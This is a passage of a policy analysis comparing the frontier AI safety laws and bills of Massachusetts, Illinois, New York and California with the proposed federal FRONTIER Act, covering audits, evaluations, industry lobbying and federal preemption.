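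The amendment includes only part of what Wisor wanted, however. The evaluator could call a model dangerous in a published report, but, as Ryan notes, the state couldn't use the findings to halt AI development. A release ban like the one New York abandoned would have added the missing enforcement power. Without one, Massachusetts would have to rely on publicity and on any use courts or customers made of the report.

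The proposal may not become law. It is part of a large economic development bill, and the state's House of Representatives voted 148 to 2 for a version with no frontier AI provisions. Six legislators have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). One of them is Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions. Governor Maura Healey, who would have to approve the final bill, left AI safeguards out of her original proposal.

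The talks were still under way on 3 December. Aaron Michlewitz, the House's chief budget writer and one of the six negotiators, said legislators might not finish all 12 bills then in such talks. His Senate counterpart, Michael Rodrigues, who is also a negotiator, was optimistic. Supporters of any bill left unfinished when the session ends on 5 January 2027 would have to start again in the new legislature.

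### Are there any auditors to hire?

Trade groups opposed the Illinois audit on the grounds that nobody is qualified to do it. NetChoice (2026), a technology industry association, argued that there are no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods for checking frontier model safety, yet companies could owe up to $3 million for failing to comply. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told legislators that the bill would have private firms make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Adam Kovacevich, head of the industry group Chamber of Progress, complained to WIRED about "untested auditors" and a system that was "all liability and no standards".

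Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that a group of legislators had looked into this before deciding to keep the audit. They found small specialist firms and large international accounting firms that could do the work. Wisor told WIRED that companies were widely expected to use the "Big Four" accountants: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. He also suggested members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of research organisations that includes METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

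The trade groups are right that the profession is young, as California's Assembly committee recognised in 2025. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which doesn't help much if none exist for this subject. But the objection is weaker than the trade groups suggest, because Illinois requires little more than checking whether a company has followed its own written procedures. That is ordinary work for a large accounting firm, even when the procedures concern something new. The act also covers only a handful of companies, so it doesn't need a large profession.

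The objection would be stronger against the Massachusetts evaluations. An evaluator has to judge whether a model could help with a weapon or escape its developer's control, which an accountant can't do by reading the company's procedures. The amendment would have the state's attorney general publish standards for evaluators, explore a licensing system and, if the legislature provides the money, help new evaluators get started. But the attorney general would have up to a year to produce this plan, and the evaluations could begin before it is ready. It would have been more sensible to set the standards before requiring the evaluations.

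The amendment says that an evaluator may not depend financially on the company, but it lets the company pay the evaluator at market rates if nobody has arranged other funding. A small research group whose only possible customers are a few AI companies may find it hard to stay independent of them, even if it certifies its independence to the attorney general. Government or pooled funding would help, and the amendment has the attorney general look for it.

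The federal government may partly settle the dispute before either state does. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, an AI task force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the developers meet that deadline, they will have auditors a full year before Illinois requires them, and trade groups will find it hard to keep saying that there are none.

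### Wiener and Economic Security California Action

Wiener and Economic Security California Action are much less visible in these debates than the other two groups. The reports on SB 315 by Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois and WIRED quote neither of them. That doesn't prove much, since reporters covering an Illinois bill had little reason to contact people in California.

In September, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called for a safety pact. The pact was a request to the companies, and supporting it doesn't commit him to any particular state law.

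The closest thing to a view from Economic Security California Action comes from its national affiliate, Economic Security Project Action. On 16 September, the affiliate and Encode signed a letter to the leaders of the US Senate, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The signatories wanted audits of AI models to be "both mandatory and conducted independently", and they urged Congress to let states add their own rules. The California group did not sign the letter, which doesn't endorse any state's bill.

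## Matching laws or stronger ones: the arguments and the federal question

OpenAI wants other states to go no further than Illinois. Ryan reported that in August 2026, while Massachusetts legislators negotiated over the proposed evaluations, the company was pressing for a uniform state standard in line with the Illinois law. Inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means ..." Fowler said. Encode and the Secure AI Project apparently disagree, since they support the Massachusetts proposal.

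### OpenAI's case for matching laws

OpenAI calls its plan "reverse federalism": with Congress deadlocked, a few large states pass matching laws that together act as a national standard. Lehane, the company's chief of global affairs, described the plan in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, an interview published shortly before Illinois passed SB 315. He modelled it on data privacy, where technology lobbyists won near-identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Many privacy advocates saw those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they prevented people from suing.

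Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, made the full argument that July. He wrote that a federal law would be best, but that matching state laws can achieve much of the same result. They also make a federal law easier to pass later, because the biggest states will already agree on its contents. His three core elements were a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. The list leaves out whistleblower protection and CalCompute, Olle's priority. When states add more, he argued, regulators find the rules harder to enforce and developers spend money on compliance that they could have spent on safety.

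Lehane also doubted that states could review the most dangerous capabilities, because that takes specialist staff and access to classified systems, which the federal government has and a state attorney general generally doesn't. He still wanted states to be laboratories of democracy, but in areas "beyond frontier safety", such as youth protection, electricity policy and AI education.

This point has some merit. Brandeis's case for state experiments assumed that other states would bear no risk. But suppose the Massachusetts evaluations delayed a model that could help a hospital in Ohio find security flaws in its software. Ohio would bear some of the harm from an experiment it never voted for. OpenAI makes roughly this complaint when it warns that the evaluations would slow the release of defensive cybersecurity models.

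Other parts of the argument are weaker. Lehane worried especially about start-ups and small companies, but the heaviest duties in the three state laws fall only on large developers. Massachusetts wouldn't need to employ its own experts because private evaluators would examine the models, although they might lack classified information too. The state couldn't halt development itself, so any delay would have to come from the staff time and model access the evaluators needed, and Lehane's essay doesn't estimate either.

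The federal testing he preferred was also optional at the time. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the scheme the White House announced in June 2026 let companies volunteer their models for testing before release.

### Calvin's answer, and Wisor's

Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken SB 1047 and SB 53, and that it had watered down New York's RAISE Act, largely by pressing Governor Hochul to align it with California's law. If he is right, New York lost its release ban because OpenAI persuaded Hochul to match California.

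Calvin isn't neutral, since OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53. But Lehane himself said OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping the two laws through the governors. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, denied that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions.

Calvin was surprised that OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 with the audits in it. He would have predicted that the company would push for a bill without audits, the same as the other two laws. He thought the endorsement looked like "a deliberate reset" after a period in which OpenAI had seemed "extremely reactive and haphazard". He also called some of the complexity here "genuinely tricky".

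Matching laws are understandably a tricky issue for Encode. OpenAI's campaign for them helped weaken the New York bill, according to Calvin, and then helped a stronger one pass in Illinois. An advocate who opposed matching on principle would have had to turn down OpenAI's help with the audits.

The Secure AI Project answered with Wisor's complaint that companies without an outside auditor "grade their own homework". Wiener had rejected the same charge against SB 53 three months earlier. According to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026), he said that the public and experts do the grading, because they can read the safety plans and see which companies have "cruddy protocols". Wisor has the better argument on whether companies follow their plans, because the public and experts can judge the quality of a published plan but can't see whether the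 company followed it.

### Anthropic's position is its own

Anthropic has also backed stricter state laws. It called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", Ryan reported, and it wants states to adopt tougher rules while there is no federal standard. Its position overlaps with that of Encode and the Secure AI Project in Massachusetts, but as a developer Anthropic would have to obey the law, and it competes with OpenAI. Its support could partly reflect self-interest if the law would require less change from Anthropic than from its rivals.

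Anthropic earlier offered legislators a template framework that asked for much less than the Massachusetts proposal does. In a CSIS comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments, that framework was one of the two lightest and the only one without security measures to protect models from theft. Encode takes no corporate money, so its agreement with Anthropic on a bill doesn't imply a joint strategy.

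### How closely do the laws match?

The laws in California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions, duties and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. CSIS found that the state bills and international rules it examined all require developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce their models' risks. The American states also agree on which companies and disasters to cover, while the European Union covers more models and more kinds of harm.

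A company that already follows SB 53 could therefore comply with the other two laws fairly easily, because stronger laws have so far added work without imposing contradictory requirements. It could report every incident by New York's shorter deadline, which would also satisfy California, and hire the auditor that Illinois requires, since California doesn't forbid audits. One safety framework, with small changes, should serve all three states. The Massachusetts evaluations would cost more, but a company could pay for them without breaking any other state's law.

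That could change if many states joined in. Ten states might each require a separate evaluator, with different schedules and rules about who qualifies. Much of that work would be duplicated, and OpenAI would have a stronger case. States could avoid most of the duplication by accepting one another's audits and evaluations, and they could still require different levels of safety.

Laws that start out identical may also diverge. New York's new office can write its own rules, and California will review its definitions every year. Three regulators could also interpret the same wording differently.

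Outside experts mostly treat SB 53 as a good beginning. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can keep up. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a dilemma: governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The report credits it with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws but adds that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". (One member of its writing group now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI.)

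Carnegie's dilemma supports copying at first and diverging later. If every state has the same law, they all collect the same kind of evidence and nobody learns whether audits or evaluations work better, but results are hard to compare when no two laws are alike. States would probably learn the most from a shared base with a few additions in some states, which is close to what the country has now.

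### The standard keeps moving

The meaning of "match the other states" has changed. In December 2025 it meant matching SB 53, which doesn't require audits. By July 2026, after Illinois had acted, Lehane considered independent audits essential to the national standard, and in August OpenAI recommended the Illinois law as the model for Massachusetts.

This undercuts his idea that states should experiment only on other subjects. Illinois experimented with frontier safety, and OpenAI adopted the result as part of its model. If Illinois had only matched California and New York, the supposed standard would still lack audits.

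States haven't always moved toward stronger laws, though. CSIS suggests that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", in which New York and an earlier Massachusetts bill moved quickly towards California's law once the state settled on a less controversial version. The most demanding proposals have generally failed, while more modest ones that resemble what companies already do have become law. Illinois is the exception on audits, and the largest company in the debate supported the stronger bill there. OpenAI opposes the stronger provision in Massachusetts, so that state will be a harder test of whether states can keep strengthening their requirements.

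### Washington tries to stop the states

Congress could end the debate through preemption, in which a higher government's law displaces the laws of a lower one. It could set a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so.

In 2025, the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. IVN's *California Lawmakers Push Back on Federal AI Regulation Ban* lists the Consumer Federation of America, Common Sense Media and the Los Angeles Alliance for a New Economy among the many organisations involved in the dispute. Lawmakers removed the moratorium from the bill that summer amid opposition from both parties, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

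The idea of a moratorium soon returned. In The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, Wiener complained that "it keeps coming back" and compared it to *Night of the Living Dead*. In November, members of Congress wrote a letter opposing both a new moratorium and a planned executive order. The letter, released by Matsui's office (2025), praised SB 53 as a "common-sense framework" that could align with any future federal standards.

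President Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones, CSIS explains. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and funding limits. Wiener called the attempt to tie AI laws to broadband funding "shameful", Route Fifty reported. He thought it absurd for the federal government to do nothing about AI and also forbid the states to act.

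By June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a draft that offered federal safety rules in return for three years of preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all objected. Seven weeks later, the pair introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the date as 23 July and lists five original cosponsors.

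### Would SB 53 be enough for the whole country?

Wiener said in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had argued the opposite in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. ARI considered the law a good first step but found four gaps in it. The FRONTIER Act would fill most of them (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

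| Gap that ARI found in SB 53 | What the FRONTIER Act would do |
|---|---|
| Verification: no systematic check that companies keep their commitments | Yearly compliance audits for large developers; licensed outside bodies judge whether the very largest have adequate safeguards |
| Standards: no minimum quality for those commitments | Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks |
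| Updating: no agency can change which companies or incidents the law covers | Department can update the framework requirements; it can raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them |
| Emergency response: no power to act on an imminent danger | Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or in-house use |

ARI's complaint about updating applies mainly to Congress. A state legislature that passes hundreds of bills a year can amend its AI law when the technology changes, while Congress may take years even when its members agree. The other three gaps matter just as much in a state that copies SB 53. ARI pointed out, for instance, that SB 53 would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovered in a model it had already released.

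ARI published the paper, and it isn't a statement by SB 53's co-sponsors. It links to an October 2025 post by Woodside, but that doesn't make the Secure AI Project responsible for the paper's conclusions. ARI presented the RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably risky releases as a better approach, but New York has since dropped that ban.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident is broader than California's too. It covers any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not anyone gets hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. The Act's emergency powers are stronger still, because a first order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, with renewals, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

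The largest developers face an odder standard, which requires only that their safeguards be good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expected its model to cure several diseases could argue that this benefit justified a substantial risk of catastrophe.

### What the states would give up

In return, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and evaluations, and incident reporting. These areas nearly match Lehane's three core elements and cover most of SB 53, the Illinois audit and the Massachusetts evaluations. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws that don't target developers. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the bill, praised its uniform standards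 in a statement from Obernolte's office.

The preemption section leaves some surprising gaps. It doesn't define "new," so California could argue that its existing law survives. Whistleblower protection and CalCompute are outside the three areas, and a ban on releasing dangerous models apparently is too. Read literally, the section could prevent Massachusetts from requiring an evaluator's report but not from passing the kind of release ban that Newsom vetoed in SB 1047. Developers would surely argue in court that Congress hadn't intended that.

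State laws could also lapse before the federal requirements take effect. Companies would have a year after enactment to publish federal frameworks and arrange their first audits, but the preemption section doesn't set a later starting date. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. Lori Trahan's office included the institute's comments in *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable reactions.

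### Floor, ceiling or trade

**Encode** wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, but it hasn't ruled out accepting limits on state laws in exchange for federal rules. In the same collection, Calvin called the FRONTIER Act "very much a step in the right direction" and "meaningfully better" than the June draft, but warned that important issues remained. He didn't say whether preemption was one of them. Two months later, Encode signed the September letter asking Congress to let states add their own rules, which the bill would largely prevent. Most likely, Encode values the federal rules enough to negotiate over the bill but would prefer it without the limits on state laws.

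**Economic Security California Action** is harder to place, because only its national affiliate signed the September letter.

The best clue to the **Secure AI Project**'s position on federal rules is the Illinois law, which Wisor helped shape. One clause accepts a federal standard with comparable audits. This is a trade of sorts, though Illinois offers it voluntarily and can withdraw it. There is no evidence that the group asked for the clause or would accept a ceiling imposed by Congress.

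**OpenAI** comes closest to accepting a federal limit on state laws. Lehane wanted a single national regime for frontier safety, and he found many provisions of the June draft "worthy of support" when it still included three years of preemption. However, he never used the word "preemption," and he wrote that state laws "will not all be identical."

Anthropic has tied its support for tougher state laws to the absence of a federal standard. This leaves open whether it would want states to keep adding rules once Congress had acted.

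**Wiener** wants a high federal floor and has generally treated state laws as second best. In January 2025, as the Trump administration dismantled federal AI safeguards, he told Playbook's *A State's Issue* that protecting the public was "going to have to happen at the state level". In May 2026, Mission Local (2026) quoted him as saying that in an ideal world there would be federal AI standards.

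Scott Wiener's campaign platform, *AI That Benefits Everyone*, would build on SB 53 but adds that "transparency is not enough". It calls for a federal regulator, minimum safety standards and independent checks on compliance. Courts could stop development at a company that repeatedly and wilfully broke the standards. These proposals would fill at least two of the gaps ARI identified, verification and standards. Newsroom America reported that Wiener also backed a kill switch requirement after his election.

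He is less clear about what he would trade for all this. In February he said SB 53 should not be "the end or the exclusive approach", which sounds like support for a floor. In November he opposed "broad" preemption, and he promises in his platform to defend states' right to govern "when Washington won't". Neither position rules out a narrow ceiling if Washington did govern, and the FRONTIER Act's supporters could say they are offering this.

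Wiener may have to decide soon. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current session ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. By then Wiener will have a vote in the House. He told Lotz's outlet, Axios, that Congress can't "take a year or two to figure it out".
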